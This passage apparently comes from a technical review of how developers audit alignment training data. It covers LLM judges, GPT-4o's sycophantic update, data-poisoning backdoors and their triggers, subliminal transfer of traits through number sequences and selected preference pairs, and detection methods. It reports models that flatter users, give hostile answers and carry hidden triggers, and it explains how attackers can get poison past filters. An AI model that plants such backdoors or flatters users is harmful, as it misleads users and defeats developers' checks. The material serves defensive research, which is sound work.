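Conflicts between principles leave even more to the judge. A constitution might have three principles: answer the question, respect adults' choices, and protect life. For the hiker, the first two favour the list and the third favours caution. A judge that gives each principle one vote would choose the list, while one that puts protecting life first would choose caution. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a judge given only the principles has to decide their order of priority itself. It proposes running several explicit voting methods alongside the judge and using their disagreement to measure how much the constitution leaves open.

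A developer can set the priorities with examples instead. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to a dataset's labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A few hundred labels produced much of the gain. For three of four judges, fitting the weights also worked better than naming the same six attributes in a rubric. But the new weights reproduce the priorities of whoever wrote the labels, so the developer still has to decide whose labels to use.

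*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (September 2026) describes how one project divided the checking between a model and people. Seven scholars spent about a year writing and reviewing data to express a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law, which they revised as they went. They produced 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs. A language model, Gemma3-27B, screened the demonstrations only for general quality, and team leads reviewed those with low ratings. Only people judged whether an answer fitted the framework. The scholars did not claim to represent what Muslims in general believe. They had authority only over the framework they had defined, so a developer who uses the data has to decide whether it suits the people the model will serve.

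The three team leads often disagreed, even when using a framework they had largely written themselves. They compared pairs of answers from models trained with and without the new data, and for each pair chose one answer, a tie or "both fail". Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.142, though all three leads preferred the models trained on the new data overall. The framework seems to have helped them agree on the overall preference but not on individual cases. Some of the disagreement may also come from pairs of nearly equal answers, since kappa fell to 0.036 when both models had learned from the new demonstrations.

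The result shows that a single lead's verdicts would be a poor answer key for testing an LLM judge on conformity with the framework. The project did not run such a test, so the result is not evidence that a machine would do badly. The project also excluded a small number of items on which reviewers could not reach enough agreement. This makes the data more consistent but leaves out the hardest questions, so the model's answers to them will depend on its earlier training.

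People therefore have to choose the rule, interpret it where it is unclear and amend it when it leads to bad results. Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that the central task is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count. An accurate automated judge can inform that process by listing the cases where different readings of the rule give different answers. If it picks one reading without showing the disagreement, people lose the chance to argue about it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with US judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A court would normally set out the competing definitions and give reasons for preferring one.

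The experts' disagreement also supports an objection to relying on people. Three specialists could not agree on how to apply their own framework, and ordinary raters often contradict themselves within days, so it may seem odd to let their judgments override those of an automated judge that applies a rule the same way every time.

This objection is partly right. A choice that someone might not repeat deserves little weight, and a rule that people have discussed and written down is a better guide than thousands of hurried choices. People's stated general preferences may also be steadier than their individual choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, and 46.8% edited them, but most edits were small.

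When people's answers about values are unstable, that is a reason to ask them better questions and give them more time, but it doesn't give a machine the authority to answer for them. An automated judge may consistently apply an interpretation of a rule that nobody with authority over the rule has approved, and its consistency makes the error harder to notice.

### User approval as a label

Developers can avoid arguing about rules by letting users decide. A thumbs-up is easy to collect, comes from the person the model is meant to serve, and is a fairly accurate record of their approval. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows what can go wrong when approval influences training.

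On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably contributed, but does not claim they were the only cause. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a report quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

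Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It gave the positive results more weight than the vague impressions of a few testers, and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

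The user tests had measured approval correctly. The mistake was to treat approval in the moment as a sign that the model was good for its users. Other evidence suggests that this gap between approval and benefit is not limited to one update. In PRISM-X, models trained on people's preferences became more sycophantic by half a point on a ten-point scale. Among answers of equal length, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. GPT-4o, used to simulate users, favored sycophantic answers to a similar degree, so replacing the participants with it would not have exposed the problem.

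The episode also gives some support for written rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and a judge that checked the new model's answers against that passage might have measured, before the launch, the problem that made testers uneasy. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches based on qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good.

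## Poisoned examples that inspection can find

An attacker who poisons training data intends the behaviour that results, whereas OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o flatter its users. The attacker can add or rewrite demonstrations, add preference pairs whose "chosen" answer shows that behaviour, or swap the labels on existing pairs.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose an attacker wants a model to discourage people from seeing a doctor, but only when they mention the (invented) Larkfield Clinic. The poisoned examples would pair the clinic's name with that advice, and the rest of the dataset would be unchanged. A developer who tested the model on ordinary medical questions would find nothing wrong, because none of the questions would mention Larkfield.

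In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the preference data for a reward model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studied how added preference pairs teach a model to mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably.

### How few examples can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe attacks by that percentage, which implied that larger datasets were safer. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to create a backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100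 documents but worked at every size with 250, which made up only 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Those documents were part of pretraining, but the team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But in runs on 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model.

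Mixing poisoned examples with clean ones is therefore a weak defence, and it can even make the problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect alone can create a backdoor once mixed with clean ones, so a trial run on only a supplier's file can miss the danger.

Anthropic, which took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on 100 German questions with English answers weakened the German backdoor, and the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo then responded to the trigger less than 30% of the time. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted in pretraining data survived clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

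The figure of 250 also doesn't carry over to preference pairs, which Souly and colleagues did not test. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, with 10% of the pairs poisoned so that the chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI. Both models learned to prefer that answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they expressed the view in only 30% and 7% of new cases. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work concluding that an attacker may have to add a large number of pairs.

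### Counting words

If the poisoned examples share a rare trigger, a program can often find them by counting:

1. It counts each word in the dataset and in a trusted reference dataset of about the same size.
2. It divides the first count by the second. If a word is missing from the reference, the program counts it as occurring once, to avoid dividing by zero.
3. It flags every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a limit.

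If "Larkfield" occurs 250 times in the dataset and never in the reference, its ratio is 250. "Antibiotics" might occur 900 times in the dataset and 850 in the reference, for a ratio of 1.06. But if the reference contained little medical text, "antibiotics" would also have a high ratio, and the program would flag hundreds of good answers.

An older filter called ONION needs no reference dataset. It removes each word in turn and tests whether the sentence becomes more predictable to a language model. Ordinary text also contains many words that a sentence could do without, so the filter can flag clean examples. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ONION caught every example with a rare-word trigger but also flagged between 59% and 85% of the clean examples.

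Counting words across whole records can't catch swapped labels, because a swap leaves the same words in the file. A developer would have to count words in the chosen and rejected answers separately and look for a name that appears unusually often in the chosen ones. Even then, a few hundred swaps on a common subject could look like honest mistakes. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which existing defences gave only limited protection against such attacks.

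### Asking a language model

An LLM judge can look for suspicious content even when no single word is unusual. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples and list suspicious themes, then flag matching examples across the whole dataset. In a second version, they replaced the list with a full description of the attack. In some tests, they also gave their word counter an unrealistic advantage by using a clean version of the poisoned dataset as its reference.

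The main attack in *Phantom Transfer* leaves no visible mark, and these filters do not stop it. Before using them on it, the researchers checked that they worked on known attacks:

| Dataset | Filters know the attack? | Word count: poisoned caught | Word count: clean flagged | Judge: poisoned caught | Judge: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with the trigger "BadMagick" | No | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
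| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean data | No | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |

Draganov and colleagues explain that the examples in the 6% had no trigger but were still misaligned, so a developer might want to remove them anyway.

The dishes dataset uses harmless-looking content to change a model's behavior more broadly. The word counter caught none of it, presumably because no single word was unusual. The judge caught all of it, but only after the researchers described the attack. In another test, they mixed 1,035 examples containing a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary ones and gave GPT-5 the key to the code. It flagged every coded example and no others. A developer who buys a dataset will rarely have this kind of information about an attack.

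Without one, the results can be much worse. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the risk of whole datasets, eight from published attacks and five benign. The agent audited each dataset 20 times. When it could only read the data, it caught 23.1% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at 5%. The 23.1% is a rough figure, because a 1% rate is a single false alarm in 100 audits of benign data.

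Egler and colleagues chose attacks whose individual examples pass content filters, and a few of these attacks leave little for any reader to notice. The agent also opened examples one at a time, so it could easily miss a small amount of bad data in a large benign set. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* read every example. Doing that and knowing what to look for may help a judge find poison more than being a stronger model would.

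### Grouping similar answers

A backdoor has to teach the model some particular behaviour, so the poisoned answers may resemble one another even when the triggers are well hidden. Chen and colleagues built a detector that ignores the triggers and looks for this resemblance:

1. A small reference model answers each prompt. The program splits the answer in the dataset into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference answer. If any sentence has very little overlap, the example is suspicious.
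2. The program turns each suspicious answer into a list of numbers, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that answer but rare in the others. A clustering algorithm then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clean answers to different prompts have little in common, so they form a loose group. The program keeps the loosest group and discards all the others as poisoned.

The researchers tested it on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one set of questions about short texts, with 1%, 2% or 5% of the examples poisoned. In the main results, it caught about 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false-positive rate of 0.0%. In one run on a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% of the examples poisoned, it caught only 65%.

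On clean data, the detector flagged 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the three datasets. Its third step keeps only one group, so it discards good examples whenever the program forms two or more. A few thousand flags on a clean dataset are therefore not evidence of an attack.

These tests were also easier than tests on most alignment data would be. A text has a limited number of good translations, so a reference model's attempt is a useful comparison. Two good apologies or poems may share almost no phrases, so the first step would flag nearly all of them as suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are still difficult.

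The method may also struggle when poison is very rare. The first step wrongly marked up to 15% of clean examples as suspicious. At that rate, if 1% of a dataset is poisoned, about 6% of the suspicious examples are poisoned, which is enough to form a clear group. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, under 0.2% of the suspicious examples would be poisoned. When the researchers skipped the first step and clustered data with 1% poison directly, they lost between 23% and 44% of the clean examples, so 0.2% could well be too small a share.

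### Finding 250 examples in a million

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is this rare. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%:

poisoned examples flagged = 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238

clean examples flagged = 0.05 × 999,750 ≈ 49,988

precision = 238 / (238 + 49,988) ≈ 0.5%

A reviewer would have to read about 210 flagged examples for each poisoned one. At a minute per example, one person would need about five months to read all the flagged examples.

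The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024% for half of the flags to be right. Published figures are often rounded too coarsely to show whether a detector is that good. A rate reported as 0.0% could be anything below 0.05%, and 0.05% of a million is 500 false alarms, twice the number of poisoned examples.

Requiring two detectors to agree improves precision if they make different mistakes. If two detectors like this one made fully independent errors, about 226 poisoned and 2,500 clean examples would remain flagged, and precision would rise to 8%. In practice, both would probably flag some of the same odd but harmless examples, such as answers in dialect, so the gain would be smaller.

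The developer could also delete everything flagged without reading it. This would remove 5% of the data and leave about 12 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. That may be worthwhile for a large dataset. However, detectors flag what is unusual, so the deleted 5% could include most of the examples about a rare disease or in a minority language. Before deleting anything, the developer should at least check which subjects and sources would lose the most examples.

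### Reading a random sample

Some teams rely on people to read a random sample. If they read 1,000 examples from the same dataset, the chance of meeting at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

To raise it to 95%, they would have to read about 12,000 examples, or 200 hours' work at a minute each.

A reader may also see a poisoned example without recognising it. A single answer that discourages someone from seeing a doctor looks like an ordinary bad answer, and its mention of Larkfield looks incidental. A reader would need at least two such answers to notice the connection, and the chance of finding two in 1,000 examples is under 3%. It is uncertain how often people would recognise the poisoned examples they read. Draganov and colleagues thought their poisoned examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

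The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge that builds its list of themes from 1,000 examples. There is a 78% chance that none of those examples is poisoned, in which case the judge will catch the poison only if its list happens to include a broader theme that covers it, such as bad medical advice.

Sampling by source can take much less reading, but only if reviewers know which supplier to distrust. Suppose the million examples come from 200 suppliers with 5,000 each, and all 250 poisoned ones come from the same supplier. They make up 5% of that supplier's file, so a random sample of 60 from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. Without knowing which supplier to check, reviewers would have to read 60 examples from every supplier, which is again 12,000.

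### What a flagged cluster means

Software is much better than people at searching a million examples, but people are better placed to find out why a group of examples looks alike. Suppose a detector returns 240 answers that all end with "Your local pharmacist can help with this." The supplier's instructions may have required the sentence, an annotator may have pasted in answers from a chatbot that often ends this way, or a pharmacy chain may have paid for it. Any of these would produce the same text. OpenAI's goblins would also have formed a striking cluster, although no attacker had put them there.

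Sorting the flags into groups also eases the base-rate problem. A reviewer doesn't have to read 50,000 examples if most of them fall into a few dozen groups with an obvious innocent explanation, such as code formatting or drug names. A program can list the accounts and dates behind each group that remains unexplained, if the records exist. A person then has to read the supplier's instructions, question the annotators and find out who owns the company.

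A developer may want to remove poisoned examples whether or not someone planted them deliberately. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) included a scenario with no attacker, in which a company carelessly collects news articles that lean to one side. When they fine-tuned models on datasets with at most 2% politically slanted examples, the bias scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum.

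Motive matters more when the developer decides what to do with the supplier's other data. A careless supplier has no reason to hide its mistakes, so a search for the same pattern will probably find most of them. An attacker can run the published filters before delivery and keep only the examples that pass. The defender does have the advantage of inspecting the poisoned examples after the attacker has chosen them, which is why Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". But if the evidence points to a deliberate attack, the developer should still set aside everything from that supplier, including the examples that no filter flagged.

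## Manipulation that no single example shows

A backdoor usually leaves something in the data that a filter can find, such as the Larkfield Clinic's name beside bad advice. But in what researchers call subliminal learning, a trait can pass from one model to another through examples that have no visible connection with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiments in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature.

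### A preference for owls, sent as numbers

The first experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. One copy, the teacher, had a standing instruction that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The researchers asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A program then removed every reply that broke the required format, leaving only replies made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The other copy, the student, had no instruction about owls. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

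They then asked the student 50 versions of the question "In one word, what is your favorite animal?" It answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. The team repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and all ten students named their teacher's favourite more often after training. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect, and numbers from a teacher with a different favourite often made the target animal less common. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so much of the signal must lie in their order.

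Harmful traits passed through numbers too. The teacher in this test was a GPT-4.1 model that gave broadly hostile answers because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed every reply containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of two well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The test questions ended with a request for about nine words, one per line, which made them resemble the training data and strengthened the effect.

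In another version, closer to what developers buy, the hostile teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer and a high alignment score from an LLM judge, which removed 56% of them. One of the remaining solutions correctly calculates that a night guard walks 16,000 feet in eight laps of a warehouse. The student trained on such solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder.

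### What inspection found

Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits by reading the most frequent number replies themselves. They also prompted a model to identify the trait behind the data, and it did no better than chance. When they put examples, up to the entire dataset, in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's favourite animal did not reliably change. The judge that screened the mathematics solutions could barely distinguish the hostile teacher's work from an aligned teacher's. At the chosen threshold, it would have rejected 37.3% of the aligned teacher's solutions.

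In the human inspection, the researchers read only a selection of outputs and did not measure a detection rate. Poisoning experiments support the same conclusion. No filter that Draganov and colleagues tested on their main attack flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when given a description of the scheme, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

### Why the starting point matters

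Students built on a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably pick up its preference, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a general message about owls that any capable model could learn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, but an OpenAI developer has said that those two models share the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) describe how a model's outputs for input x respond to small changes in its weights. If both models started from the same weights, their outputs for x differ by about J(x)d. Training the student to close that gap, with squared error as the measure, moves its weights in the direction

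u = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

u · d = average of ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models started from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects that difference, which obscures the trait's small contribution.

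The proof covers a single small training step on the teacher's full outputs, but the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. Cloud and colleagues therefore leave open exactly when the transfer occurs. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces it to a small set of "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. An owl-prompted teacher might write 574 where a cat-prompted one would write 581, and neither number would look odd.

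The effect is also less dependable than the owl result suggests. Cloud and colleagues found large effects in the open model Qwen2.5-7B for a few animals, but weak or negative ones for most. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. But the post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right settings* reports the effect for LoRA matrices of every size, and other researchers have produced it without LoRA by training a model's embedding matrix directly. A failed transfer in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe in another.

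### Visible content with an invisible effect

In emergent misalignment, which is easy to confuse with subliminal learning, the bad content is visible in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting models also became more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, as Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) explain in the lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as their misaligned teacher.

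A programmer or a security scanner could find many of the flaws, and a developer who removed those examples would remove the cause of the misalignment. But inspecting the code would not reveal that training on it would change the model's answers about boredom or ruling the world. Context also matters. The broad misalignment did not appear when the same flawed answers followed prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. A reviewer who graded only the answers would have rated both datasets the same.

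An earlier emergent-misalignment experiment used a dataset of numbers, some with sinister associations. Because misalignment still appeared without such numbers, Cloud and colleagues suggest that some reported cases of emergent misalignment may involve subliminal learning.

### Preference pairs that lean the same way

Number sequences are rare in alignment data, but ordinary preference pairs can also carry a trait, without anyone writing new examples. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) observe that almost any pair leans very slightly towards or away from almost any trait. If someone selects enough pairs that lean the same way, the effects add up. In one demonstration, a model answered in Spanish after training on selected pairs that contained no Spanish.

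To measure how a pair leans, they compare log-probabilities with and without an instruction s that describes the trait:

w = [log P(chosen | prompt, s) − log P(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log P(chosen | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

The same score can serve as a test for a suspected trait. Take the pair about why the sky is blue, where the chosen answer credits the scattering of light and the rejected one credits the sea. A developer who suspects that the dataset teaches flattery might get these (invented) values:

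| Instruction | log P(chosen) | log P(rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −52.0 | −55.0 | 3.0 |
| "Always agree with the user" | −53.1 | −56.4 | 3.3 |

The score of 0.3 means that the instruction multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Neither answer flatters anyone, and a score of this size for one pair is not evidence of manipulation.

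Suppose scores in a trusted dataset average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of 10,000 purchased pairs average 0.1 with the same spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of the purchased pairs lean away from flattery. But the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of only 0.01, so a shift of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

The test only works for traits that somebody thinks to test, and data that nobody has tampered with can also favour a trait. For example, pairs that reward politeness may also favour agreement. A high average is therefore only a reason to investigate, and the developer needs a comparison set with similar subjects and style.

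Unlike the owl numbers, selected pairs can affect models unrelated to the one that selected them. Shetty and colleagues explain this with an approximation that represents each instruction, and each prompt with its response, as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the response's log-probability. Training on many examples then moves the model in the direction of the sum of their lists. If different models represent the same examples in similar ways, a selection made with one will push another in a similar direction.

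Signing each record does not catch this kind of manipulation either, because every pair can be authentic, with its real author, annotator and original label. The supplier manipulates the data only by choosing which pairs to deliver, so the developer needs a record of the selection rule and, if possible, the full pool.

### A judge that passes on its own preference

Manipulation could also enter through the preference labels. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. The researchers labelled the sequence whose probability rose most under the animal instruction as "chosen" and the one whose probability rose least as "rejected". They then trained the neutral model on these pairs with DPO, and trained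 another copy on the same pairs with every label swapped.

The table shows how much the preference for the target animal changed compared with a control. The first column of results comes from students trained on numbers that a biased teacher wrote, as in the owl experiment.

| Animal | Biased teacher's numbers | Biased judge's labels | Same labels, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
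| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the model in the expected direction, and swapping them reversed the movement. For pandas, the labels had hardly any effect. The paper reports larger effects than the original method for cats and lions, but it adds the normal and swapped shifts together. When compared with the control alone, the judge's labels had a slightly smaller effect than the teacher's numbers for cats.

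Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per pair, but the judge's scores also determined which two of five sequences to keep, which gives 20 possible ordered pairs, or about 4.3 bits. The paper's other headline claim, that the effect grows over repeated rounds of training, held for supervised fine-tuning but not for DPO, where the total effect shrank for all three animals.

Most LLM judges simply state a choice, and the evidence that they pose this threat is much weaker. When the researchers asked the judge which of two sequences better reflected its "inner preferences", the results were inconsistent. With the animal instruction alone, the model trained on normal labels preferred the target more than the model trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect ran in the wrong direction for all three. A judge that had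 undergone biased fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. There is therefore better evidence for a threat from a supplier who deliberately scores answers by probability than from an ordinary judge with an accidental bias.

### Searching for a prompt that explains the dataset

If an instruction to the teacher shaped the data, a program can try to recover that instruction. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, introduced a method for this called SALVE. It rests on a simple fact about probability: on average, no other instruction makes unfiltered data as probable as the instruction that produced them. SALVE looks for a good approximation in three steps:

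1. It places 128 adjustable lists of numbers where the model's standing instructions would go. Training changes these numbers, but not the model, until the dataset becomes as probable as possible.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its instructions, which turns the numbers into text.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that make a sample of 256 training examples most probable.

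In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal, the resulting prompt named the animal. Seven standard methods for optimising prompts never named it in 20 runs each. In one of these methods, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and the scores of its earlier attempts. Its best proposal for the cat data was an instruction to be a strict solver of number puzzles, which is a sensible reading of the data but misses the preference for cats.

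SALVE also found the animal in datasets that had barely changed the student. Hu and colleagues concluded that the data contained the trait but the usual training method had not passed it to the student. When they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, the same kind of data did affect Llama models that had seemed almost immune.

The method also works on preference data. The researchers used the log-probability score to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public collection, so that training on them would make a model sycophantic. They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. Another model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach. In 10 of the 15 runs, the guesses included sycophancy at least 60% of the time, and every model had at least one such run. In the other five runs, the guesses almost never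 included it. Results for pairs selected to teach hostility to humans were similar for most models.

On random pairs from the same collection, the guesses almost never matched either trait. But there were only 15 control runs, and a method with a 10% false-positive rate would produce no false alarms in 15 runs about a fifth of the time. Scoring the guesses also required knowing the trait. One run on the sycophancy data recovered a prompt asking for mean replies, and another recovered one asking for sarcasm and pictures of cats. A developer who did not know the trait would have to decide which prompts to believe.

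SALVE missed the teacher's bias far more often when it came from steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity, than when it came from a written instruction. Only 22 of 108 runs produced a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search tested a prompt that named it but selected one that fitted the data better. A short text cannot express everything that a change to a model's internals can. A recovered prompt may also describe only the strongest pattern in a mixed dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to have hidden effects. For the number sequences, they also ran SALVE on the model that had written the data, and a buyer may not know which model that was.

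### Looking at the data through a model

Another approach uses a model's internal activity to examine the data. *SAFER* (2025) does this with reward models. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, breaks the reward model's activity on each chosen and rejected answer into separate features. The method selects the features that differ most between the two answers, has GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is to safety, and keeps only those with the highest rating. The researchers used these features in experiments on poisoning and cleaning preference data.

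This can show a developer, in understandable terms, what a reward model has learned to favour. It also relies on GPT-4o to recognise which features matter. Some features will differ in any large preference dataset, so a difference is a lead to follow up. Using the method as a detector would require measuring its detection rate and false-positive rate on known data.

Hidden traits may be particularly hard to find this way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examines a model's activity and gradients on subliminal data before any fine-tuning, to test what a developer could recover at that stage. It also finds that trained students imitate their teachers' individual activations rather than their broader meaning. If so, a search for a feature representing owls could fail even though training on the data will make the student prefer them.

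### Training a model on the data and testing it

A developer can also skip interpreting the dataset, fine-tune a trial model on it and test how the model behaves. This catches traits that the dataset causes, however it causes them, provided that the trial model can acquire them and somebody tests for them.

Because of the first condition, the trial should start from the same weights as the model the developer intends to train. A small model from another family would take less compute to train, but it would probably have learned nothing from the owl numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found a hidden trait can disappear when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differs between training and testing. The developer should therefore test with the system prompts used in training as well as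 those users will encounter.

Rare behaviour takes many answers to find. Cloud and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of eight questions. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, those 1,600 answers have about an 80% chance of including at least one case. They would not reveal a trait that none of the questions touch on.

Egan and colleagues tried to avoid having to guess the trait. In their method, STIFLE, one teacher produces several datasets on different tasks, and a fresh copy of the same base model is fine-tuned on each. STIFLE then looks for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy. Coding and dialogue require different skills, so the weight changes from learning them should differ, while the change from a trait the teacher puts into every dataset should stay nearly the same.

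Suppose three datasets push the weights 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 units in the direction of a trait, and 2, 6 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance:

trait: 1 / 0.005 = 200

skill: 6 / 10.67 ≈ 0.56

The trait now dominates. The full method makes this adjustment for all directions at once, with û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how the changes vary and move together. The developer then exaggerates the change in direction û and reads the model's answers. When the change was exaggerated enough, models mentioned the hidden animal when answering unrelated questions. Egan and colleagues report that they used STIFLE to recover the animal preferences without specifying what to look for, and that removing the direction suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of skill.

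STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to judge whether the exaggerated model shows a disposition or only a skill. It can miss a trait that is much stronger in some datasets than in others, or one that the tasks themselves require. Egan and colleagues consider missing an uneven trait largely harmless, because such a trait is not reliably inherited. That seems too optimistic for a developer who plans to train on the one dataset where the trait is strong. The method also needs several datasets from the same teacher, so it is better suited to auditing a supplier's model than to auditing a single file.

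### Agents that compare before and after

An auditing agent can combine these sources of evidence. In some set-ups tested by Egler and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet 4 agent could question the model before and after fine-tuning and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as well as read the dataset. It could also tailor the benchmark by adding a suspected trigger to every request or translating the requests into a code. After each audit, it gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

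The columns show the share of attacks detected when the threshold allowed no false alarms, 1% or 5%.

| What the agent could use | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

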